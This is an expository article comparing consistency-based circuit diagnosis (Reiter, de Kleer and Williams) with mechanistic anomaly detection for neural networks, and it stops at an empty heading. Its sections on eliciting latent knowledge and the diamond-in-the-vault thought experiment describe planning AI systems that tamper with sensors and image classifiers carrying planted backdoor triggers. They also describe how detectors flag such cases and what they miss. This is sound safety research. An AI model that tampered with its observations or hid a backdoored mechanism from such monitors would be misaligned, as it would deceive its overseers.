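# Consistency-Based Diagnosis and Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

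## Diagnosing a device and asking why a network gave its output

Consistency-based diagnosis works out which parts of a malfunctioning device may have failed. It starts from a description of how the device should work, assumes that every part is working normally, and withdraws as few of those assumptions as the observed misbehavior requires. The artificial intelligence researchers Raymond Reiter, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams developed it in the 1980s, chiefly for electronic circuits. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, applies to neural networks, such as language models and image classifiers. It aims to flag an input on which a network produces its output by some mechanism other than the usual one, even when the output itself looks fine.

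Both methods need an account of normal operation before they can start. An engineer gets this account from the device's designer, but nobody has written one for a network. Many of the differences between the two methods result from this.

### The troubleshooting problem

*Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) describes the problem an engineer faces when a device misbehaves. The engineer has some observations of the device and a description of how its parts connect and what each part does, and must work out which parts could have failed in a way that explains the misbehavior.

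Their worked example is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. The first and second multipliers feed the first adder, and the second and third multipliers feed the second adder. With the inputs they chose, every multiplier should give 6 and both adders should give 12, but the first adder gives 10 while the second gives 12 as expected.

The first adder and the two multipliers that feed it are the only components (named parts that can be assumed to work or to be faulty) that affect the bad output. Suppose that just one of them has failed. The adder might be adding 6 and 6 and getting 10, or the first multiplier might be multiplying 3 by 2 and getting 4, which the working adder then adds to 6. The second multiplier can't be the single fault, because it also feeds the other adder. If it were giving 4, the second output would be 10 as well, and that output is correct. That leaves the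 first adder and the first multiplier, and a reading taken on the wire between them would show which one is faulty.

This reasoning uses no knowledge of how adders break. It needs only what an adder is for and where the wires run.

Tracing a bad output back along the wires works for adders and multipliers because they have inputs and outputs, but many parts don't. Hamscher and Davis also describe two equal resistors in series, with 10 volts at the top and 0 at the bottom. The point between them should read 5 volts but reads 1. There is no "upstream" here, but the prediction of 5 volts assumed that both resistors had their rated resistance, so at least one of them must be off and both are suspects. The pair is called a conflict, which is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given the observations. The formal theory adopted this approach, which also covers the adders.

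### Rules of thumb and models of the design

An older way to troubleshoot is to remember what went wrong the last time. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, calls this the experiential approach. A typical rule is that when the system misbehaves in a certain way, a particular component has failed in 90 percent of cases. Reiter's example is MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis using rules that encoded physicians' judgment, without an explicit model of how the body works.

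Such rules can work well when there are many past cases to draw on, but a new device has none. Lucas (1997), in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation*, gives this lack of cases as the main practical reason for reasoning from the design. He adds that even for a familiar device, listing all the ways it can fail may take more work than describing how it works correctly.

The model must accurately describe normal function. Such models are easier to get in electronics than in medicine, where Lucas knew of only limited use of the approach. Reiter did not dismiss experience, but he thought any general theory of diagnosis would need a precise account of reasoning from first principles, and he set out to supply one. Consistency-based diagnosis in its original form models only normal behavior. "Model-based diagnosis" is the wider term, because it also covers programs that reason from a model of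 how things go wrong, as CASNET did for the course of glaucoma.

Reiter had forerunners. In 1976, de Kleer's work on electronic circuits introduced the notion of a conflict. In 1984, Michael Genesereth's program DART described designs in formal logic and used a theorem prover to find suspects, and Randall Davis published a program that reasoned from the structure and behavior of digital circuits. By 1987, Hamscher and Davis had listed nine such programs and argued that, despite their apparent variety, the programs used a small core of nearly equivalent techniques.

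### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training and then stay fixed. The input, such as an image or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. In the simplest design, each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with the input.

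Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The examples come from a population of inputs called the training distribution. A network that does well on that population may do badly on inputs outside it.

Even language models that count as small can have billions of weights. The two used in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) have roughly seven and eight billion.

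It would be wrong to conclude that a network's owner lacks information about it. The file of weights and the code that runs them fix every arithmetic step, which is more than any circuit diagram does for a physical circuit. What the owner lacks is a statement of what each piece is for. The specification of an adder includes the sentence "the output is the sum of the inputs," and that sentence lets a technician call 10 a wrong answer. No such sentence exists for a given weight. Training arrived at its value because the value lowered the error. In the circuit, at least one component, whether the adder or a multiplier, got its arithmetic wrong. In a network running on sound hardware the additions and multiplications all come out right, on the troubling inputs as on the ordinary ones. (The contrast is an analytical one; neither Reiter nor Christiano draws it.)

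Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the missing descriptions after the fact. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, for instance, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search image classifiers for "circuits," portions of the network that suffice to reproduce a given behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) call full reverse-engineering of large models intractable and present anomaly detection as a way to get some of the benefit without it.

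### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem that led Christiano to anomaly detection. In its hypothetical example, a network is trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program uses those predictions to choose actions. Plans that keep everything safe and plans that interfere with the cameras will both look good on camera.

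*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), Christiano's informal 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a network predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts that they will show a diamond. This may be because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. The predicted images can be the same in each case.

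Christiano proposes starting from a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, then finding the explanation of why the network predicts a diamond in those situations. He distinguishes two senses of "why." One answer is that training pushed the network to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay put. The other refers only to the weights and the inputs. Christiano wants the second kind, because the weights already determine what the network does, whatever process produced them. For a network that contains something like a simulation of physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture does not change. Given a new input, one then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted picture.

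Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and built an object that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation, that the atoms in front of the camera stayed in place, no longer applies. Tampering with the cameras breaks the explanation at a different point, since they no longer record light from the diamond. Christiano even considers a replica that is perfect down to the last atom. Ordinarily the atoms stay in place because small disturbances cannot shift them, but in this theft an enormous disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

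From such cases Christiano concludes that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. If an action did achieve this, he thinks it could plausibly be defined as not stealing the diamond. A skeptic may doubt this argument because it depends on what counts as "the reason." Christiano acknowledges that the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, and he wrote the post partly to show why it wanted one.

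The vault is a thought experiment, but researchers can build small cases with the same structure. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane." It may be responding to the ordinary features of an airplane, or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to label "airplane." A behavior planted this way is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called the trigger.

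### What the methods share, and what they return

Both methods describe normal operation, assume that the case in hand is normal, and react when that assumption fails, though neither literature makes the comparison. For a circuit, the design describes normal operation. Diagnosis assumes by default that each component *c* is not abnormal, written ¬AB(*c*), and these assumptions fail when a fully working circuit could not give the observed output. For a network, the description is the usual explanation drawn from the trusted set. The method assumes that this explanation also covers the new input, which is false if the network reaches its output in some way that the explanation leaves out.

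The two inquiries start for different reasons. The technician investigates because the device output 10 when it should have output 12. In the vault, the picture shows what everyone hoped to see, so a detector has to examine inputs that nobody has complained about.

The two methods also return different kinds of answer. Diagnosis returns suspect components, such as the first adder or the first multiplier in the example, and in general it returns several competing sets of them that meet Reiter's definition. The repairer can then replace a suspect component. Mechanistic anomaly detection returns a flag on one input, in practice usually a score that someone compares with a threshold. The flag does not identify which weights or layers are responsible. Johnston and colleagues suggest using it to filter out the episode or to prompt a closer look, and Keenan and colleagues would examine the flagged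 case with interpretability methods. A flag also does not mean that the network needs repair in the technician's sense, since the network may still behave as usual on nearly every other input.

### Whether one method descends from the other

The two approaches are similar in structure, but there is no documented evidence that one came from the other. Christiano's 2022 post does not mention Reiter, de Kleer or model-based diagnosis. In it, Christiano builds on the Alignment Research Center's earlier work, points to Redwood Research's "causal scrubbing" as another possible way to make "explanation" precise, and credits two machine-learning papers with introducing him to the problem of detecting backdoor attacks.

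Two later papers on the subject draw on statistics instead. Johnston and colleagues took many of their methods from the statistics of outliers. Keenan and colleagues adapted influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model. Neither paper cites Reiter or de Kleer.

At least one author on anomaly detection cites Reiter and applies his theory. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a dissertation at Oregon State University, applies consistency-based diagnosis to networks of rain gauges. A gauge blocked by dust reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading, so a simple range check cannot catch the fault. Several blocked gauges close together are even harder to detect because their readings agree. Tematelewo treats each gauge as a component and combines Reiter's framework with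 probabilistic models of the whole network. Two of the three methods beat existing ones at finding clusters of blocked gauges. However, the components are physical instruments that a technician can visit, and the half of the dissertation about computer vision uses a separate system.

Reiter's theory also appears in research on explaining the outputs of AI systems. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presents it as one approach to explanation, and *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) relates it to formal accounts of what caused a particular event. Reiter computes diagnoses using hitting sets, which are sets that share at least one member with every set in a given collection. Hadad and colleagues apply the same mathematics to the inner workings of networks, using smallest hitting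 sets to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behavior. They point to earlier work on formal reasoning and provable explanations in which similar constructions were already central. They study interpretability and do not try to detect anomalies.

One post and two papers are a small sample, and people absorb ideas they never cite. Still, it would not be surprising if researchers had reached the same ideas independently, because that had already happened within the study of diagnosis. Reiter reported that de Kleer and Williams had independently reached his central characterization of diagnoses, and that David Poole and his colleagues had separately noticed its connection with default logic, the formal study of assumptions that hold until something contradicts them.

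## Reiter's definition of a minimal diagnosis

A reader could find the suspect components in the circuit of multipliers and adders by tracing the wires. Reiter wanted a definition that would work for any device with a logical description and any number of simultaneous faults.

Reiter's definition starts from a finite list of component names and a system description, a set of logical sentences describing how each component normally behaves and how the components are connected. An observation is a further set of sentences about one occasion, for example that one input was 1 and one output was 0. The theory does not give inputs and outputs any special status. Reiter's sample sentences include one from medicine, that an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute.

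### A rule that allows for exceptions

Suppose the system description said, without exception, that an and-gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A wrong output from a broken gate would contradict this, and in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The description and the observation together would therefore yield no useful information, including which gate might be broken. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* illustrates the problem with an and-gate that feeds an or-gate.

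Reiter therefore adds a condition to the rule:

ANDG(*x*) ∧ ¬AB(*x*) → out(*x*) = and(in1(*x*), in2(*x*))

In words, if *x* is an and-gate and *x* is not abnormal, then its output is the "and" of its two inputs. If the gate is abnormal, the sentence puts no restriction on its output, which may be right or wrong. A wrong output now contradicts the system description only together with the assumption that certain gates are normal, and a diagnostician can withdraw that assumption.

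Reiter took the predicate AB from the computer scientist John McCarthy. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used it to express everyday generalizations that have exceptions. Circumscription is a method of reasoning that assumes that as few things have a given property as the known facts allow, and McCarthy applied it to abnormality. For example, a bird flies unless it is abnormal in a certain respect. Penguins and ostriches are abnormal in that respect, so the rule does not imply that they fly.

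McCarthy attached abnormality to aspects of a thing rather than to the whole thing, because everything is abnormal in some way. A penguin is abnormal in that it cannot fly, but that should not cast doubt on whether it has feathers. Reiter's basic rules are coarser and treat a gate as either normal or abnormal, although he allows several kinds of AB where a description needs them.

### The full adder

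Reiter's main example is a binary full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits and gives the total as a sum digit and a carry digit. It has five gates:

- X1, an exclusive-or gate, takes the first two inputs. (An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.)
- X2, another exclusive-or gate, takes the output of X1 and the third input, and produces the sum digit.
- A1, an and-gate, takes the first two inputs.
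- A2, another and-gate, takes the output of X1 and the third input.
- O1, an or-gate, takes the outputs of A1 and A2, and produces the carry digit.

The inputs 1, 0 and 1 add up to two, which is 10 in binary, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1. The physical circuit gives a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0, so both outputs are wrong.

Reiter lists three diagnoses: {X1}, {X2, O1} and {X2, A2}. To check each diagnosis, the table lists what each gate must output if the gates outside that diagnosis are normal.

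| Gate | All gates normal | X1 faulty | X2 and O1 faulty | X2 and A2 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| X2 (sum digit) | 0 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| O1 (carry digit) | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

Bold marks the output of a faulty gate. The last three columns all end with the observed sum digit of 1 and carry digit of 0. If X1 wrongly outputs 0, that one fault makes both digits wrong, even though the other four gates work correctly. If X1 is working, each wrong digit needs a separate fault. X2 then receives 1 and 1 and should output 0, so X2 must be faulty. The carry digit can be wrong because O1 output 0 despite receiving a correct 1 from A2, or because A2 wrongly output 0.

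No other combination is needed. A1 can't account for the wrong carry digit, because a working or-gate that receives a 1 from A2 outputs 1 whatever A1 sends.

### The principle of parsimony

Withdrawing all five normality assumptions would also remove the contradiction, but the resulting diagnosis, that every gate is broken, would be useless. There are 32 ways to label five gates as normal or abnormal, and 22 of them are consistent with what the adder did. Reiter's principle of parsimony narrows the 22 to three by rejecting any labeling that would still be consistent if one or more of its abnormal gates were relabeled as normal.

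His Definition 2.4 makes this exact. Write SD for the system description and OBS for the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components such that

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(*c*) : *c* in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(*c*) : *c* not in Δ}

is consistent. In other words, one can suppose that everything in Δ is faulty and everything else is normal without contradicting the design or the observation. "Minimal" means that no smaller set contained in Δ would do. For {X2, O1} this is easy to confirm, since a fault in X2 alone leaves the carry digit unexplained and a fault in O1 alone leaves the sum digit unexplained.

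Minimality depends only on a diagnosis's own subsets, so a minimal diagnosis need not have the fewest faults. {X2, O1} has two members and {X1} has one, but both are minimal because neither contains the other.

Usage also changed after 1987. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) calls any consistent labeling a "diagnosis," so all 22 qualify. It uses the clearer term "minimal diagnosis" for what Reiter originally called a diagnosis.

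### When nothing looks wrong

A minimal diagnosis exists whenever the system description and the observation are consistent with each other before any parts are assumed to be normal. If they remain consistent when all the parts are assumed to be normal, then by Reiter's Proposition 3.2 the empty set is the only diagnosis, since every other set contains the empty set and so isn't minimal. For example, if the adder had output 0 and 1, no part would be suspected of being faulty.

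This proposition sounds obvious, but it has a drawback. Poole's *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* considers two inverters in a row, where an inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The input is 1 and the output is 1, as the design requires. Both inverters may have worked, or both may have passed the 1 along unchanged, so that their errors canceled. The observation fits both explanations, and only parsimony favors the first.

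Poole does not discuss neural networks, but the broken pair of inverters has the same structure as Christiano's diamond theft. Under Reiter's definition, the inverters' minimal diagnosis is empty unless someone also reads the value on the wire between them. An anomaly detector can look for such cases because it can inspect all of a network's intermediate values.

### How the working parts determine the faulty ones

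By Reiter's Proposition 3.3, if Δ is a minimal diagnosis, then the system description, the observation and the normality of the components *outside* Δ together imply that every component *in* Δ is abnormal, so we don't need to assume the faults separately.

For {X2, O1}, we assume only that X1, A1 and A2 are normal, so X1 must output 1. X2 receives two 1s and should output 0, but it output 1, so it is abnormal. A2 also receives two 1s and outputs 1, so O1 should output 1. But O1 output 0, so it is also abnormal.

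Because Δ is minimal, assuming that all the other components are normal always implies that every member of Δ is faulty. If some member could still be working, a smaller set of faults would already be consistent, and Δ would not be minimal. Reiter uses this result to simplify the definition, so that testing a candidate set only requires checking that the other components can all be normal.

However, the implication shows only that O1 is abnormal if X1, A1 and A2 are normal. The diagnosis {X1} has an equally valid derivation from different assumptions. If X2 is normal, its output of 1 and the 1 it receives from the circuit's third input mean that X1 sent it a 0. A normal X1 would output 1 given its inputs of 1 and 0, so X1 is abnormal.

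### A new reading can overturn every diagnosis

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never takes away a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and diagnosis lacks it.

The adder shows how drastic the failure can be, because a single measurement can rule out all three original diagnoses. A1 is normal in all three, so it should output 0. If a technician measures its output as 1, A1 must be abnormal. O1 must be abnormal too, since it received a 1 and output 0. The sum digit still requires a fault in X1 or X2, so the new diagnoses are {X1, A1, O1} and {X2, A1, O1}.

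Reiter's example uses the multipliers and adders. If multiple faults are allowed, the circuit has four minimal diagnoses: the first multiplier; the first adder; the second and third multipliers together; and the second multiplier with the second adder. The first two require the second multiplier to output 6, and the other two require it to output 4, so measuring either value would rule out two of the diagnoses. A reading of 5 would rule out all four and leave four new minimal diagnoses, each with three faulty components.

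Reiter proved that if every current diagnosis implies either that a certain reading will occur or that it won't, then any new diagnosis that results from taking the reading is a refuted diagnosis with more components added. The search for new diagnoses can therefore start from the refuted ones.

### Diagnoses as sets of default beliefs

Reiter had already developed a logic for such provisional conclusions in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), which treats them as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. A default is a rule that permits a belief as long as nothing else one accepts contradicts it. An extension is a full set of beliefs reached by starting from the known facts, applying as many defaults as can hold together, and adding everything that follows.

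A diagnostic problem can be written as a default theory. The facts are the system description and the observation, and each component *c* has one default: if it is consistent to believe ¬AB(*c*), believe it. The extensions of this theory correspond one to one with the minimal diagnoses (Theorem 6.1 of the 1987 paper). Each extension consists of exactly the sentences that its diagnosis "predicts," meaning those that follow from the facts and the assumption that all components outside the diagnosis are normal.

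The reason is that keeping as many normality assumptions as possible is the same as giving up as few as possible. For the adder, one extension keeps the defaults for X2, A1, A2 and O1, and contains the consequences that X1 is abnormal and outputs 0. The second keeps the defaults for X1, A1 and A2, and the third keeps those for X1, A1 and O1. These two keep fewer defaults than the first, but they are still extensions because adding another default to either would cause a contradiction.

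Anyone who keeps each normality assumption until the facts and the other assumptions rule it out will arrive at a minimal diagnosis, so parsimony doesn't need a separate rule. Which diagnosis they reach depends on which assumptions they keep first, and default logic gives no reason to favor one extension over another. A cautious reasoner might accept only what all the extensions share. For the adder, that includes the belief that A1 works, which a reading of 1 on A1's output wire would refute.

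In these terms, which are not Christiano's, anomaly detection has a single default assumption, that the usual explanation covers the new input. With only one default to keep or drop, there are no competing diagnoses to compare for parsimony. Reiter's method starts with a separate default for every part, so it can identify which parts may be faulty as well as raise an alarm.

### When a smallest set is the right guess

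Whether parsimony is a good guide to the truth depends partly on what we mean by a normality assumption. McCarthy lists several uses of such defaults, and some have nothing to do with frequency. For example, by convention, a customer who orders a cage for a penguin should mention that the bird can't fly, because otherwise the builder may reasonably put a top on it. This convention would be valid, if wasteful, even if most of the birds that people ordered cages for were flightless. Another use is to stand in for unknown probabilities.

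Assuming that a gate works may be only a convention about where to start, in which case a minimal diagnosis is not necessarily a likely one. If the assumption is instead a substitute for a probability, we can ask when it gives the right answer.

If components fail independently, each with the same probability *p* below one half, then the most probable diagnosis is the one with the fewest faults, as *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* notes. Each additional fault multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is less than 1. When *p* is 0.01, for example, a fault in X1 alone has 99 times the prior probability of faults in both X2 and O1. Reiter also thought {X1} was the most likely diagnosis for the adder, because components normally fail independently. But he declined to build a preference for fewer faults into the definition, because it would discard two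 double faults that he found plausible.

He was right to keep them, because the favorable case no longer holds when some parts are much less reliable than others. Poole and Provan, in *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, describe a circuit of four gates that should all be open. Current flows if gate *a* has shorted, or if *b* has shorted along with *c* or *d*. Gate *a* fails with probability 0.016, and the others fail with probability 0.1 or 0.15. Given that current is flowing, a double fault in exactly *b* and *c* is more likely (about 0.34) than a fault in *a* alone (about 0.28).

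In their example, if "*a* has shorted" leaves open what happened to the other gates, its probability rises to 0.41. Read the same way, "*b* and *c* have shorted" has a probability of 0.38, so the single fault is again more probable. Reiter's definition uses the stricter reading, in which everything outside the diagnosis is normal.

In both of these comparisons the most probable hypothesis is minimal, but this isn't always the case. In *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Peng and Reggia (1986) study a model in which disorders cause symptoms with known probabilities. Adding an unnecessary disorder to a hypothesis can make it more likely if the extra disorder is common and produces one of the symptoms much more reliably than the disorders already listed. For example, a rare disease that occasionally causes a cough may be a less likely hypothesis than the same disease plus a cold. Peng and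 Reggia expect such cases to be exceptions when every disorder is rare. They consider choosing the hypothesis with the *fewest* faults much less reliable, because it requires disorders that are all rare, about equally common, and usually produce their symptoms. They report that in medicine the relevant probabilities can differ by a factor of a million.

Reiter's ordering by set inclusion is one choice among several. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) replaces it with a general preference among hypotheses and keeps the consistency tests.

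More parts may also be broken than a minimal diagnosis lists. Suppose X1 has failed and A1 is stuck at 0. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, A1 should output 0 anyway, so its fault has no effect on the observation and {X1} remains a minimal diagnosis. A technician who replaces X1 and repeats the test will see the correct digits, but the adder will still output the wrong carry the next time its first two inputs are both 1.

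## Computing diagnoses from contradictions

Reiter's definition of a minimal diagnosis doesn't include a method for finding one. The obvious method is to go through the sets of components, smallest first, and test whether assuming that the components in each set are faulty removes the contradiction. Each component added to the system doubles the number of sets, and Reiter rejects this method as too inefficient for large systems. Both Reiter and de Kleer and Williams instead start from the contradictions. They first work out which normality assumptions can't all be true together, and then look for the smallest sets of assumptions they can withdraw to remove every contradiction.

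### From readings to conflicts

The circuit of three multipliers and two adders illustrates each step. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) sets the circuit's inputs to A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. The multipliers M1, M2 and M3 compute X = A × C, Y = B × D and Z = C × E. The adders A1 and A2 compute F = X + Y and G = Y + Z. Both outputs should be 12, but F measures 10 and G measures 12.

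A program carries the known values through the components one step at a time. It records each new value along with the components it assumed to be working.

| Wire | Value | Calculation | Components assumed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 × 2 | M1 |
| Y | 6 | 2 × 3 | M2 |
| Z | 6 | 2 × 3 | M3 |
| F | 12 | X + Y = 6 + 6 | A1, M1, M2 |
| G | 12 | Y + Z = 6 + 6 | A2, M2, M3 |
| Y | 4 | F − X = 10 − 6 | A1, M1 |
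| G | 10 | Y + Z = 4 + 6 | A1, A2, M1, M3 |

The sixth row works backwards through an adder, from its output to one of its inputs. A physical adder passes signals in one direction only, but F = X + Y is an equation, so the measured F and the calculated X determine Y.

The fourth row gives the first conflict. If A1, M1 and M2 all worked, F would be 12. F is actually 10, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

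The second conflict comes from G, even though its reading of 12 is the value the designer intended and matches the prediction in the fifth row. The last row predicts G differently, starting from the bad reading at F and assuming nothing about M2. If A1 and M1 are working, M2 must have output 4. If A2 and M3 are also working, A2 adds that 4 to the 6 from M3, so G should be 10. The reading is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict. The same reasoning earlier ruled out M2 as the only fault.

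A2 and M3 have no effect on F, so tracing wires back from the bad output would not reach them. They are in the second conflict because a correct reading can be incompatible with an incorrect one elsewhere.

The agreement in the fifth row, however, does not show that any part is free of faults. De Kleer and Williams draw no conclusion when a prediction matches a reading, because a faulty part may happen to behave correctly on those inputs.

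Adding a component to a conflict always gives another conflict, since extra assumptions cannot remove a contradiction. Keeping the minimal conflicts, those with no smaller conflict inside them, is therefore enough. Of this circuit's five conflicts, only the two above are minimal.

### Hitting sets

At least one member of each conflict must be faulty. A set that contains at least one member of every conflict is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict unhit. By Reiter's Theorem 4.4, the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

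A proposed set of faults Δ restores consistency exactly when it hits every conflict. If Δ misses a conflict, it treats every member of that conflict as normal, so the contradiction remains and Δ is not a diagnosis. If Δ hits every conflict, the components outside Δ cannot form a conflict, because Δ would not hit it, so they can all be normal without contradiction. The minimal sets that restore consistency are therefore the minimal sets that hit every conflict.

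For the circuit, the two minimal conflicts are

{A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}.

A1 and M1 each belong to both sets, so {A1} and {M1} are diagnoses. M2 belongs only to the first set, so it must be combined with a component from the second. Combining it with A2 or M3 gives the diagnoses {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. Combining it with A1 or M1 is unnecessary, since either of those is enough alone.

If only one component can have failed, the suspects are simply the components that appear in every conflict. Reiter shows that this justifies Randall Davis's earlier method for diagnosing digital circuits, which was to intersect some of the conflicts and then test each remaining suspect.

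### Reiter's tree

The theorem is hard to apply in practice because finding a conflict means proving a contradiction, which can take a lot of computation. A theorem prover that searches for every proof will also find the same conflict many times, through trivially different proofs. Reiter's algorithm, DIAGNOSE, therefore calls the prover only when it needs a conflict, and each call returns just one.

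It grows a tree. For the circuit, the first request might return {A1, M1, M2}, which becomes the label of the root. Three branches lead down from the root, one for each member, and each branch stands for the decision to blame that component. At the end of a branch, the algorithm asks the prover for a conflict among the components not yet blamed:

- With A1 blamed, no conflict remains, so {A1} is a diagnosis.
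- With M1 blamed, no conflict remains either, so {M1} is a diagnosis.
- With M2 blamed, the prover returns {A1, A2, M1, M3}, and four new branches lead down from there.

Two of these four branches would produce {M2, A1} and {M2, M1}. The algorithm closes both without calling the prover, because each contains a diagnosis it has already found. The other two give {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}, where the prover finds no further conflict. The whole search takes six calls to the prover.

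The tree grows level by level, so it produces single faults first, then double faults, and so on. An engineer who considers four simultaneous faults too unlikely to investigate can stop after the third level.

To save work, the algorithm closes any branch that contains a known diagnosis. It also closes a branch if another branch already contains the same components in a different order. It reuses an earlier conflict as a label wherever the branch has not yet hit that conflict. It also trims the tree when the prover returns a proper subset of an earlier conflict. For example, if the root were labeled {A1, A2, M1, M2} and the prover later returned {A1, M1, M2}, the branch for A2 would be redundant, and the algorithm would remove it and everything below it.

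### The error in the pruning

The last economy contained a mistake. In 1989 Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that it could make the algorithm lose a correct diagnosis. Their example is the collection

{a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d}, {b}.

Every hitting set must contain *b*, because of the last set, and *a* or *c*, because of the third. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {a, b} and {b, c}.

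Suppose the root is labeled {a, b}. Blaming *a* and then *b* gives {a, b}, which hits every set. Blaming *b* and then *a* gives the same set, so the algorithm closes that branch as a duplicate. Further down the *a* side, the algorithm finds the set {b}. Since {b} is a subset of the root's label, the root's branch for *a* is now redundant, and the algorithm cuts it off. That branch held the only remaining copy of {a, b}, so {a, b} is lost and only {b, c} is left.

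Each rule is reasonable alone. Closing a duplicate assumes that the original will stay in the tree, and trimming can remove the original.

The repair replaces the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which two branches can lead to the same point. When the *b* branch reaches {a, b}, the algorithm links that branch to the existing point instead of closing it. Cutting the *a* branch then removes only one of the two routes to {a, b}, so the point stays in the graph. Greiner and colleagues also make explicit that a trimmed point must take the smaller set as its new label. Reiter had discussed this in his text but left it out of the algorithm. They prove that the revised version returns exactly the minimal hitting sets.

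The error can arise only if the prover sometimes returns a conflict with an unnecessary member, because the trimming rule never applies when every conflict is minimal.

### The General Diagnostic Engine

De Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), uses only minimal conflicts. When they compared GDE with Reiter's algorithm, they had tested GDE on many digital circuits, but Reiter had not implemented his algorithm.

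GDE keeps a list of minimal diagnoses, called minimal candidates, and updates it with each new conflict. Before there are any conflicts, the only candidate is the empty set, which means that every component works. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules that out, and GDE replaces it with {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. The next conflict is {A1, A2, M1, M3}. {A1} and {M1} each contain a member of it, so they stay on the list. {M2} does not, so GDE extends it by each member of the new conflict in turn, producing {A1, M2}, {A2, M2}, {M1, M2} and {M2, M3}. It then discards {A1, M2} and {M1, M2} because they contain the existing candidates {A1} and {M1}, which leaves the same four diagnoses that Reiter's tree gives.

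GDE finds the conflicts with an assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), which de Kleer had described the year before in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). Earlier truth maintenance systems recorded the reasons for a program's beliefs and kept those beliefs consistent, so the program could explore only one set of assumptions at a time, but diagnosis needs several at once. De Kleer's earlier circuit troubleshooter had to hold contradictory values for the same wire at the same time because it used the contradictions to locate the fault.

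An ATMS attaches to each statement a label listing the minimal sets of assumptions from which it follows. After both outputs have been measured, the entries for wire Y are:

- Y = 6, if M2 works, or if A2 and M3 both work.
- Y = 4, if A1 and M1 both work.

Y, an unmeasured wire inside the circuit, can't be both 6 and 4, so any set of assumptions that supports 6 conflicts with any set that supports 4. Combining {M2} with {A1, M1} gives the first conflict, and combining {A2, M3} with {A1, M1} gives the second.

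The labels also save work when new readings come in. The entry for X = 4 lists {A1, M2} and {A1, A2, M3}. If a technician measures X and finds 6, GDE can mark both sets as conflicts without repeating the calculations behind them. GDE also uses the labels, together with failure probabilities, to choose which wire to measure. To keep conflicts minimal, GDE draws conclusions from small sets of assumptions before large ones and stops reasoning from any set that contains a known conflict.

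Passing values along wires does not find every contradiction. For example, a program might have a rule for calculating an inverter's output from its input but no rule for calculating the input from the output. De Kleer and Williams point out that such gaps make GDE miss conflicts and so keep some candidates it should have eliminated, but never make it eliminate a correct one.

The candidates the program keeps may not be diagnoses, however. Stern, Kalech and colleagues, in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis* (2012), give a simple case in which the true minimal conflicts are {C1, C2} and {C3, C4}, but the program has found only the larger sets {C1, C2, C5} and {C3, C4, C5}. Blaming C5 alone accounts for both larger sets but leaves both true conflicts unresolved. A program that can't guarantee that it has found every minimal conflict must therefore test each candidate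 for consistency before reporting it. Reiter's algorithm does this as it runs, since it accepts a set only after the prover fails to find another conflict.

### Why the problem is hard

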